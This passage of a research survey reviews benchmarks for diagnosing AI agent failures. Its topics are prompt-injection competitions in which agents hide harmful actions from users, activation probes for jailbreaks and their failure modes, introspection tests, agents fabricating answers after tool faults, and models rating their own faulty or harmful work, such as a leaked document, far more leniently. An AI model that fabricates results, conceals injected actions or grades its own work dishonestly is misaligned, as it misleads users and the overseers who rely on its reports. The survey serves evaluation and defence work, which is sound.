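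To compare models on the same material, the researchers took 198 ordinary conversations and replaced one assistant message in each with text from other sources. Fourteen models rated how likely the message was to have come from elsewhere. Opus 4.6 had the highest area under the ROC curve, at 0.80, while GPT-4o and two smaller GPT models scored below chance. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue helping, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

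That low figure may partly reflect politeness or relevance, because a user who wants help with a task may not care who wrote an earlier message. Still, a model's score when asked is a poor guide to how often it would report inserted text without being asked. Models that detected an insertion couldn't necessarily locate it either. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12 out of 1 at marking the inserted sentences. This measure probably favours models that mark many sentences, since often the whole message was inserted.

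### Disturbing a model's internal activity

An experimenter can also interfere with a model without changing any text. As a model processes words, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To inject a concept such as "bread", the experimenter records the activations for text about bread and for neutral text, and takes the difference, v. During a later conversation, the experimenter changes the activations h at one layer to

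h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt tells the model that a researcher may have injected a "thought" and asks whether it detects one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced this test with Claude models. Some of them reported injected concepts before those concepts had affected their visible output, and the production models raised no false alarms in 100 undisturbed trials.

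In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Counting only intelligible answers, the detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen3-235B and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on which layer they disturbed. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 undisturbed trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. By the Wilson interval, these results are consistent with actual false-alarm rates of up to about 11% for Qwen and 7% for Llama.

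The models were much worse at naming the concept, and were right at most 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

A disturbed model might also become more likely to say yes to any question. Undisturbed trials can't reveal this, so Lederman and Mahowald disturbed Qwen and asked it questions whose correct answer was no. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect at that setting. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

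*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) objects that the original test can't distinguish a model that detects changes to its activations from one that only notices something odd, because both conditions occur on exactly the same trials. The researchers added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone altering its activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

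Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of general sensitivity to anything irregular, but they do not claim to have shown that models lack introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can itself count as introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and that the change does not simply push the model towards a particular answer.

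A benchmark for failure analysis can leave the meaning of "introspection" open. An alarm that responds to any irregularity would be useful for detection. But the same results are poor for diagnosis, because these models could not tell a manipulated prompt from altered activations. An engineer would look in different places for each.

The models may also be able to report more than they normally do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing refusal-related directions improved detection of injected concepts by 53%, with little change in false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing them reduced detection of compromised replies. One possible reason is that refusal training discourages models from making claims about their inner states, but also leads them to object to harmful text. If so, a model's score on one of these tests would be a poor predictor of its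 score on the other.

### Reading the activity directly

Testers can train a separate classifier on a model's activations instead of asking the model itself. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, did this for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In several older open models, they found layers where jailbreaks and ordinary prompts produced clearly different patterns. They then had a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training skip the layers that reacted most strongly to each prompt. This blocked 78% of the attacks and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of ordinary prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be a serious drawback in a service where attacks are rare.

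Internal activity can contain a signal that never reaches the answer. Lederman and Mahowald found that when disturbed models answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in undisturbed trials. Later layers then suppressed those odds. *PVDetector* (2026) looks for similar signs of resistance during attacks. In its example, a recipe assistant answered an attacker's unrelated question while remarking that the subject was outside its role.

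These detectors can be misled too. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers that read activations to determine whether an agent has encountered a planted instruction can give a high score because of the text's length or position, not its malicious meaning. It also describes a gap between knowledge and action, in which an agent does not always behave safely even when there are signals that it has encountered an attack.

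| | The model's own report | A detector that reads activations |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The conversation | The model's internals |
| Output | An answer in words, possibly with a cause | Usually a score |
| Main weakness | Depends on the question and on how harmful the text is | May rely on surface cues in its training data |

The results above come from different attacks and models, so they can't show which approach detects more attacks. A fair comparison would apply both approaches to the same attacked and clean runs, with the same limit on false alarms. For now, Nguyen and colleagues recommend screening a model's output with an independent safeguard instead of relying on the model's own account.

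### Malicious instructions in documents

An attacker can plant instructions in the emails, web pages and code that an agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer.

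In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one example, an agent marks an email about an important deadline as read and omits it from its summary, so the user sees an ordinary list of messages. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The attackers could see the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers rarely can.

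Successful attacks that stay hidden from the user matter most for failure analysis, because the user has no reason to investigate. But the success rate doesn't show how often the agents recognised an attack. Most scenarios count an attack as a failure if the agent performs the harmful action and tells the user about it, or if the agent never notices the attacker's instruction and carries on with its task. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore did not necessarily recognise the 99.5% of attempts that failed.

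*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of planted instructions, similarly combines outcomes. Its language-model judge is told to label an agent "not compromised" whether it ignores, rejects or flags a suspicious instruction. Benchmark builders could separate these outcomes without new attacks by having a judge read the existing traces and record whether the agent mentioned the instruction in its reasoning and whether it warned the user.

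### Controls and questions for an attack test

For the revenue example, testers need the extra cases below as well as an attacked page and an ordinary one. Each extra case tests a different wrong explanation for a good score.

| Case | What a wrong alarm would show |
|---|---|
| An ordinary page and an untouched reply | The system suspects everything |
| A page with harmless instructions for human readers, such as how to download the report | It treats any instruction as an attack |
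| A false figure that the agent produced by itself | It blames an attacker for its own mistakes |
| A harmless sentence that the testers inserted in the agent's earlier reply, reported as a malicious instruction | It cannot tell one kind of interference from another |

In the last case, the system should report that the sentence came from someone else. A system that responds only to harmful content will fail to do this, as Qwen3-14B did with harmless openings.

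Testers should ask several questions, each in a separate copy of the same run, because an earlier question could influence the next answer. They might ask whether the agent meant its answer, whether anyone had tampered with the conversation, and whether anything in its sources looked suspicious. *Latent Introspection* (2026) varies its questions systematically in this way when asking models about injected concepts. Testers should also keep the scores separate, because an average over the first two questions would hide that Qwen3-14B did well on one and failed the other.

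When the agent finishes its task, testers have to record whether it warned the user of an attack before asking it about one. Measuring these unprompted warnings also takes more runs than measuring answers to a direct question. If a system gives an unprompted warning in 1% of attacked runs, testers need about 300 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

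## Testing with faults in tools, memory and cooperating agents

These tests measure whether a system can trace a failure to the component where it began. The fault may be a wrong search result, a detail lost from memory or a bad instruction from another agent. Such faults are usually less obvious than an attack, which leaves a hostile instruction that a reader can point to.

### Three ways to read a failed run

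Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025, and later benchmarks followed its pattern. It contains 184 traces from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and they produced 126 short traces. The other 58 traces come from Magentic-One and run to as many as 130 steps.

The researchers had GPT-4o look for the agent and step responsible for the failure using three procedures. In "all at once", the model reads the whole trace and names both. In "step by step", it sees one more step at a time, judges whether that step contains a mistake, and stops at the first mistake it finds. In "binary search", it decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with only that half until one step is left.

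In the revenue example, a model that reads everything at once can connect the 2024 date at step 3 to the false sentence at step 7. It may still attribute the failure to the writer, because the false sentence is the easiest mistake to spot.

A model that checks the steps in order should stop at step 3, where the question is about 2025 but the report is from 2024. If the model accepts the report because the agent might search again, it may stop at step 4 instead and attribute the failure to the memory. It can also stop too early, by wrongly objecting to the plan at step 1, and never reach the report.

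Binary search takes three decisions here. The model has to choose steps 1–4 over 5–8, then steps 3–4 over 1–2, then step 3 over step 4. The first choice is risky because the false sentence is in the second half, and a model that chooses that half can no longer reach step 3. If it made each choice correctly 80% of the time, it would reach step 3 in 51% of attempts.

The table averages GPT-4o's results with and without the task's correct answer, and gives the short and long traces equal weight.

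| Procedure | Right component | Exact step | Tokens per long trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the component and 14.2% for identifying the step. They came from different procedures, and the step score was less than three points better than guessing. On the longest Magentic-One traces, with 93 steps or more, all three procedures almost never identified the exact step.

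Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures. The model read the whole trace to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. The combined procedure found the exact step in 12.3% of the long traces, compared with 7.9% for going step by step through the whole trace, but it used 149,177 tokens per trace.

The procedures were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. The results of all three matched the experts' finding that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent caused the most failures. A developer could use that to decide which agent to improve first, although counting how often each agent acts might give the same answer.

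### Later results on the same traces

Newer models do much better with the same procedures. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the three procedures and two later methods on all 184 traces with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These five found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of traces, and the researchers' own method in 41.8%. GPT-4o's scores with the three original procedures are between 10% and 20% when every trace counts equally, so most of the improvement seems to come from the model.

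*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* reports higher scores for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the short traces, and Claude Opus 5 found the right component in 66.7%. On the long traces, Claude Opus 4.8 found the exact step in 39.3%, and Claude Opus 5 found the right component in 82.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long traces. If those were the sample sizes, 39.3% is 11 of 28 traces, with a 95% interval from 24% to 58%. The short-trace scores are close to those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in CatchBench.

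The same study tested whether weaker models hold the answer without stating it. Qwen2.5 7B named the right step in 12.7% of the short traces, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations picked it in 47.6%. The classifier was trained on labelled traces, so it may have partly learned where mistakes tend to occur in this dataset. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer. This raised the model's own score to 30.2%, which is better evidence that the model held the answer, though they also used labelled traces to find those parts.

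### What the record leaves out

The Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such a record. In the revenue example, developers could see that the writer stated a 2025 figure, but not whether it had seen the report with its date or only the memory's entry. The writer misread its source if it had seen the report, but had no way to notice the problem if it had seen only the entry.

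TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built in response, contains 220 natural failures from Magentic-One, the coding agent SWE-Agent and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task. Its traces include every agent's input, along with background information (the prompts and a description of the system). Removing the inputs reduced accuracy more than removing the background information. A model reading everything at once found the exact step in 28% of failures with the complete record, 21% without the background information, 18% without the inputs and 16% without either. Without either, it identified the right component in 51% of failures, down from 62% with the complete record. These results are close to GPT-4o's on Who&When, so some of the poor results from 2025 were probably due to incomplete records rather than the models.

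The best procedure also changed, to reading everything at once, which found the exact step in 28% of the full traces, compared with 16.7% for going step by step and 12.9% for binary search. Chen and colleagues suggest that the text in later steps grew too long for the model to handle well.

Re-running part of the system helped less than providing a fuller record. In this version, an agent proposed up to three possible mistakes, replayed the run to each one, changed the input to prevent it, and watched the next three steps. Exact-step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and component accuracy barely changed.

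Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, exact-step accuracy was 8% for mistakes early in a run, 19% in the middle and 52% near the end. Later mistakes tend to leave clearer evidence, such as a page that contradicts the agent's claim.

### Whether a log separates a fault from its effects

Monitoring software may store much less than a full trace. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how much five models could diagnose from reduced logs. They generated 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones. In each faulty run, one of nine components chooses a valid reference to the wrong record. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference, and a tool updates the wrong record without reporting an error. A final check then finds the mismatch.

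| What the log contains | Detection (F1) | Exact step where the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Full trace with the contents blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Names, statuses, tool calls and links between steps | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Types, statuses and links only | 82.7–100% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both reached 97.2% with the full trace, while Qwen 3.7 Max had the lowest score. Logs limited to generic fields from two common monitoring standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, gave the same result as the third row. About 98% of the answers based on them named the update to the wrong record, which is the symptom. An engineer relying on these logs would learn of nearly every failure but look for its cause in the wrong place.

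Detection was easy here because the final check always caught the mismatch. In the revenue example, however, the checker passes the answer, so a status log would show eight successful steps and no failure.

Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time. Without the record of which reference each component chose, no model found a single origin. This is largely a result of the design, because the runs come in pairs that differ only in where the fault began, and without those choices the two logs are identical. More surprisingly, four of the five models did at least as well without tool inputs and state changes. Extra detail about later events can apparently make a model less likely to find the origin.

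The identical logs also made it possible to test whether models abstain when a log does not reveal the fault's origin. The instructions told them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, but with detailed logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Asking the models to rule out other origins first reduced these rates to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5. It also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's abstention rate from 24.3% to 34.0% when the log did contain the answer.

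The five models that scored high on full traces did much worse on natural failures. On 218 traces from TraceElephant, with long inputs shortened, they found the exact step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of traces. Blanking out the contents reduced this to zero, so the contents matter for natural failures too.

### Long runs

In long runs, many correct-looking steps can follow the mistake that causes a failure. LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 natural failures from software repair, terminal work, travel planning, online services and web browsing, with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps follow the mistake. In one, a travel-planning agent records nightly room prices as the price for two nights. Later steps correct the food budget and check the plan, but the wrong room price remains.

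Zhang, Feng and colleagues label the earliest decisive mistake that no later step repaired. When one agent follows another's faulty instruction, they blame the instruction. If the planner in the revenue example had asked the search tool for the 2024 report, they would blame the planner instead of step 3.

Their method, RCTA, applies this rule. It splits the trace into segments, summarises them and uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and the most recent instruction to the agent involved. The model decides whether the mistake was already in the instruction or arose while the agent carried it out. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ECHO is an earlier method in which several model "analysts" vote.

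| Method | Right role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 26.2% | 7.6% |
| Step by step | 22.2% | 5.3% |
| Binary search | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| ECHO | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Always naming the most common role for the type of task | 40.3% | – |

Only RCTA beat the simple rule in the last row, though that rule has the advantage of using how often each role was to blame in the test data. Other models also scored higher with RCTA. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, RCTA found the exact step in 31.5% with Kimi K3 and 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 17.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol read everything at once.

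A perfect score is probably out of reach, since two people who independently labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. RCTA found the exact step in 34.8% of runs with up to 63 steps. Its accuracy on longer runs varied between 18.5% and 23.6% but did not fall steadily with length, so length alone does not explain the low scores.

### Faults in memory

Memory can carry a fault from one conversation into another. Suppose that three weeks ago the research agent stored the revenue figure without its year, and today a user asks about 2025 revenue. Today's trace begins with a search that correctly returns the stored entry, so a reader who sees only that trace will probably blame the writer.

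In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 160 natural failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. One system keeps and updates its memory in the model's context, and another (RAG) searches stored messages. The other two, Mem0 and EverMemOS, extract and store facts from conversations. For each failure, people identified the kind of error and the earliest operation that caused it, such as a particular extraction or update.

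MemTrace, the researchers' diagnostic method, records which operations created, changed or read each stored item, and links them in a graph. An agent starts from the original messages most likely to contain the answer, then follows that information forward until an operation loses or distorts it. In the revenue example, it would start from the dated report and find that the memory entry had dropped the year. The method needs the correct answer to the user's question to choose where the agent starts. A version that uses less computation has the agent search the log for keywords instead of using a graph.

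The table shows how often GPT-5.4 identified the exact faulty operation.

| Memory system | All at once | Following the graph | Searching the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in context | 0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| RAG | 52.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| Mem0 | 5.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 17.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| All four | 18.8% | 38.1% | 46.3% |

All three methods named the right kind of error in 52% to 54% of cases, so this score alone would not have shown the large differences in the table. Reading everything at once did worst because the traces can reach tens of megabytes. The procedure favours faults near the end because it discards many early operations. This matters less for RAG, which has no extraction stage where information could be lost early.

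Searching the log was more accurate overall and used about 0.3 million tokens per failure, compared with 1.9 million for following the graph. But it depended on a capable model. With GPT-4.1 mini, searching the log found the faulty operation in 9.4% of cases, while following the graph found it in 14.2%. The smaller model often mistook irrelevant search results for the missing evidence.

Deng and colleagues also used MemTrace to summarise how two of the systems fail. Mem0 tends to keep general facts about a user and drop the details. Some of its updates leave a stored fact unchanged but give it a new date, which could turn a 2024 revenue figure into a 2025 one.

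### Diagnosis by kind of fault

*VERSE* compares many kinds of fault within one coding agent. A supervising model read 1,354 failed runs, each made by planting a single fault in a run that had succeeded. For each run, the model listed candidate fault classes, which are the parts of the harness where the fault might lie. It listed 2.9 classes on average. The list included the correct class in 98.7% of runs, and the model's first choice was correct in 62.0%. The model named the exact step of the fault in 36.9% of runs and came within one step in 57.3%.

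These are the results for the six most frequent faults:

| Planted fault | Runs | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arguments in a tool call | 135 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Subtly wrong fix | 252 | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Malformed tool call | 162 | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Important edit deleted | 90 | 4.4% | 87.8% |
| Run ended too early | 169 | 0% | 100% |
| Failed attempt repeated | 244 | 0% | 3.7% |

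Two of the very low scores are mostly due to how the answers were marked. When a fault removes something, the trace has no message at that point for the supervisor to name. The supervisor named the next message in all 169 runs that ended too early and in 75 of the 90 runs with a deleted edit. Counting those answers as correct would raise the overall exact-step score from 36.9% to about 55%. The low score on repeated attempts reflects a real weakness, because the supervisor's answers were scattered across the whole loop.

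The set also contains few faults in the agent's context, such as missing earlier text. Only 6.7% of these faults made a run fail, compared with 44% to 50% of faults in tool calls, logic and edits. We can therefore learn little from the scores about lost information like the missing year at step 4.

The supervisor did worse on natural failures. In 22.6% of 208 runs from four coding frameworks, its first choice was a step that people had marked as part of the cause. Random guessing would pick such a step in 9.7% of runs.

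### Faults that agents meet while running

An agent that meets a fault while working has to notice it without being asked and decide what to tell the user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this with 30 tasks involving files, databases, a web service and a command line. They planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs by four agents. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the correct ones. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

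| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing or altered | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed reply | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command ends with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Item not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
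| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Incomplete data caused the most fabrication in every agent. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was 48,750. The fabrication rate of 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, the tool's reply contained nothing for the fault to change.

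The agents also differed in how often they fabricated answers. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5% of runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Haiku completed 62.9% of the tasks correctly, nearly as many as DeepSeek, but more than half of its failures were fabrications. The test did not include the strongest current models.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether agents are more likely to invent answers after many failed attempts, and found the opposite. On faults that never cleared, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When data was incomplete or malformed, agents seldom repeated the call at all. In a separate experiment that changed only the content of the faulty reply, agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial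 result, compared with 16.0% after an explicit refusal. Agents seem to fabricate answers mostly because they fail to detect bad data that looks plausible.

### What verification can catch

To reduce fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It advises the agent after an error and checks the final answer before the user sees it. Ordinary code tests whether the main figures in the answer appear in any tool's output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts. The model then checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

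With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain probably came from the monitor's advice, since its model was stronger than any of the agents. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts advising only after an error message, and these faults produce none. The code checks also pass an answer that the agent calculated correctly from incomplete rows. They would pass the revenue answer too, because the figure does appear in the 2024 report. Catching that mistake would require checking that the source's year matches the question.

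Telling the agents never to invent data had a similar limit. It reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it for incomplete data, where the rate was 40%. Stopping the agents from reasoning before they acted raised the overall rate to 25.6%.

### Comparing the components

The table shows how well models diagnosed faults in different components. The last row instead shows how agents behaved when they met a fault.

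| Component or fault | Failures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call with wrong arguments | Injected | Exact step: 95.6% | *VERSE* |
| Malformed tool call | Injected | Exact step: 50.0% | *VERSE* |
| Any of nine components, full log | Injected | Exact step: 33.8–97.2% | Zhu and Pu |
| Data-processing agents in Captain-Agent | Natural | Right component: 53% | Chen and colleagues |
| Web agents in Captain-Agent | Natural | Right component: 22% | Chen and colleagues |
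| Coordinating agent in Magentic-One | Natural | Right component: 38% | Chen and colleagues |
| Memory in Mem0, following the graph | Natural | Exact operation: 59.2% | Deng and colleagues |
| Memory in EverMemOS, searching the log | Natural | Exact operation: 35.0% | Deng and colleagues |
| Cooperating agents in long runs | Natural | Exact step: 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |
| Tool reply with incomplete data | Injected | Agent fabricated an answer: 38.3% | Kaynar and colleagues |

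The studies used different models and measures, so the table cannot be used to rank the components. Comparisons within a study are safer. For example, data-processing agents were easier to identify than web agents, probably because a failed script leaves a clearer record than an ambiguous search result. Even in that comparison, the order is more reliable than the percentages, which seem too low to be consistent with the 67% component accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for Captain-Agent as a whole.

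Injected faults were also easier to locate than natural ones when the same models were tested on both. This was true of all five models that Zhu and Pu tested and of the *VERSE* supervisor, even though more than one step could count as the right answer in the natural failures it was given. To find out which component is hardest to diagnose, a developer would need to test one model on traces of both injected and natural failures in every component.

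In TraceElephant, agents that browse the web or edit code caused about half of the failures, and planners and coordinators caused 18% to 29%. A benchmark with the same number of faults in every component would therefore give browsing and editing too little weight to predict how useful a diagnostic system would be for these agents.

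## Whether a system judges its own failures fairly and reports them

The judges in the tests so far mostly read runs that other systems had produced. In practice, an agent often has to check its own work. It may judge a mistake more leniently because the mistake is its own, or it may recognise the mistake and leave it out of its report.

To measure how leniently a model judges its own work, testers keep the error the same and change only whose work it appears to be. A model that overlooks an error in its own answer may lack the knowledge to spot it, but that can't be the reason if it corrects the same error in somebody else's message.

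### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, makes this comparison with errors as simple as "1 + 1 is 3". In one condition, the tester writes the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the same words stand in the user's message and the model replies to them. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right final answer | error in the user's message)

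A model that recovers equally well in both conditions scores 0, and one that recovers only from the user's errors scores 1. If a model recovers in neither condition, Tsui sets the score to 0, because there is no sign that it could have done better.

The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The table includes the results for Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger of two closed models Tsui tested.

| Level | Items | Right after the user's error | Right after its own error | Blind spot |
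|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A | 286 | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Multi-step arithmetic problems with errors planted by GPT-4.1 | 1,313 | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Harder mathematics with real errors from models' solutions | 448 | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

Sonnet 4's average blind spot is 41.4%, compared with 64.5% for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. Sonnet 4 did worst on the trivial questions, although it corrected almost all the same errors when they came from the user.

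Because the score is a ratio, testers should report both accuracies with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's blind spot rises from 63% on the middle level to 79% on the hardest, while the difference in its accuracy between the two conditions falls from 56 percentage points to 30. The higher score suggests that it judges its own work less fairly on the hardest level, but it corrects few errors there in either condition.

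Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the open-weight models by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% correct answers to 86.8%, slightly more than with reasoning on. So the models could correct these errors but usually didn't do so without the added word.

Tsui traces this to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets in the study, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's.

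The result for "Wait" lacks a clean control because every item in the benchmark contains an error. Testers should also add the word after correct answers to see how many a model abandons.

The two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the text. A reply that already contains an answer looks finished, so the most natural continuation is to stop, whereas a user's message always calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two influences, and makes claims only about a text's role in the conversation.

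### Why the formula doesn't work for natural errors

It would seem better to use errors that the model made by itself, but the formula then gives the same result for every model. Testers collect natural errors by looking for answers that the model got wrong and left uncorrected. On those answers, its accuracy in the first condition is zero by definition, so the blind spot is

1 − 0 / P(right final answer | error in the user's message) = 1

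whether the model would correct 1% of the errors in a user's message or 90%.

The useful figure here is the denominator, which is the share of its own errors that a model corrects when they appear to be someone else's. For three small models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this share ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and the kind of error. In at least these cases, the model knew enough to correct the error but didn't use that knowledge.

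The models may have been unable to correct the other 90% or so of errors, or they may have needed a better prompt. Either way, the 64.5% figure comes from a controlled comparison and doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in use. For small models, changing who seems to have written an answer would apparently correct only a small share of natural errors. This fits the earlier finding by Wu, Kapur and colleagues that small models recognised planted errors much more often than natural ones.

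### Rating work from an earlier turn

Many systems ask the model to judge its own work instead of waiting for it to correct itself. For example, a coding agent may write a patch and then decide whether the patch is good enough to merge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on such decisions.

In the main experiment, the models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated them for correctness on a scale up to 10. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that there would be enough wrong patches. They then compared three ways of asking for the rating:

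| Where the patch appears | Area under the ROC curve for GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|
| In a user's message in a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous turn, followed by a request for a rating | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

GPT-5 therefore rates a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 pair in 100 when it gives the rating in a fresh conversation, and in about 11 in 100 when it gives the rating in the same reply. The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones, so subtracting a constant from every rating wouldn't fix the problem.

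Some of the shifts were large enough to reverse a decision. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed a malicious instruction. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating the security of its code didn't consistently help.

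This last result need not contradict Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, because the two studies measure different things. Tsui's models were partway through a reply and could still change their answer, while those of Khullar and colleagues were grading work they had already finished. Reasoning training may teach a model to reconsider while it works without making it judge its finished work more neutrally.

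### Stated authorship and conversational position

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate insecure patches more leniently when told that the work is their own. They showed the same patches in fresh conversations and changed only the stated author. Each model's average rating typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The ratings changed much more when a model assessed a patch that it had just written in the same conversation.

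A statement about authorship is just another sentence in the prompt, so the model may not act on it, whereas an earlier turn is part of the conversation the model is continuing, and training rewards replies consistent with what came before. This explanation is plausible, but Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

Position alone doesn't explain the effect either. When the researchers placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's earlier turn, as if Sonnet 4 had written them, the area stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when a model rated text it had actually written, and often disappeared when the text came from another model.

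Testers usually evaluate a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples from other models or from people, so they can miss the model's leniency toward its own work. Suppose faulty patches get an average rating of 3 in such a test, and the developer decides to reject everything below 5. If the same model gives its own faulty patches an average of 6, most of them will pass. The test would not have revealed this, even if it used the same prompt the developer later deployed.

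In one study of 200 computer-use scenarios, all written in advance, models rated risky actions as safer when the actions appeared to be their own, so fixed examples revealed at least part of the bias. The study used short conversations, and the effect could be larger or smaller in an agent's run of several hundred steps.

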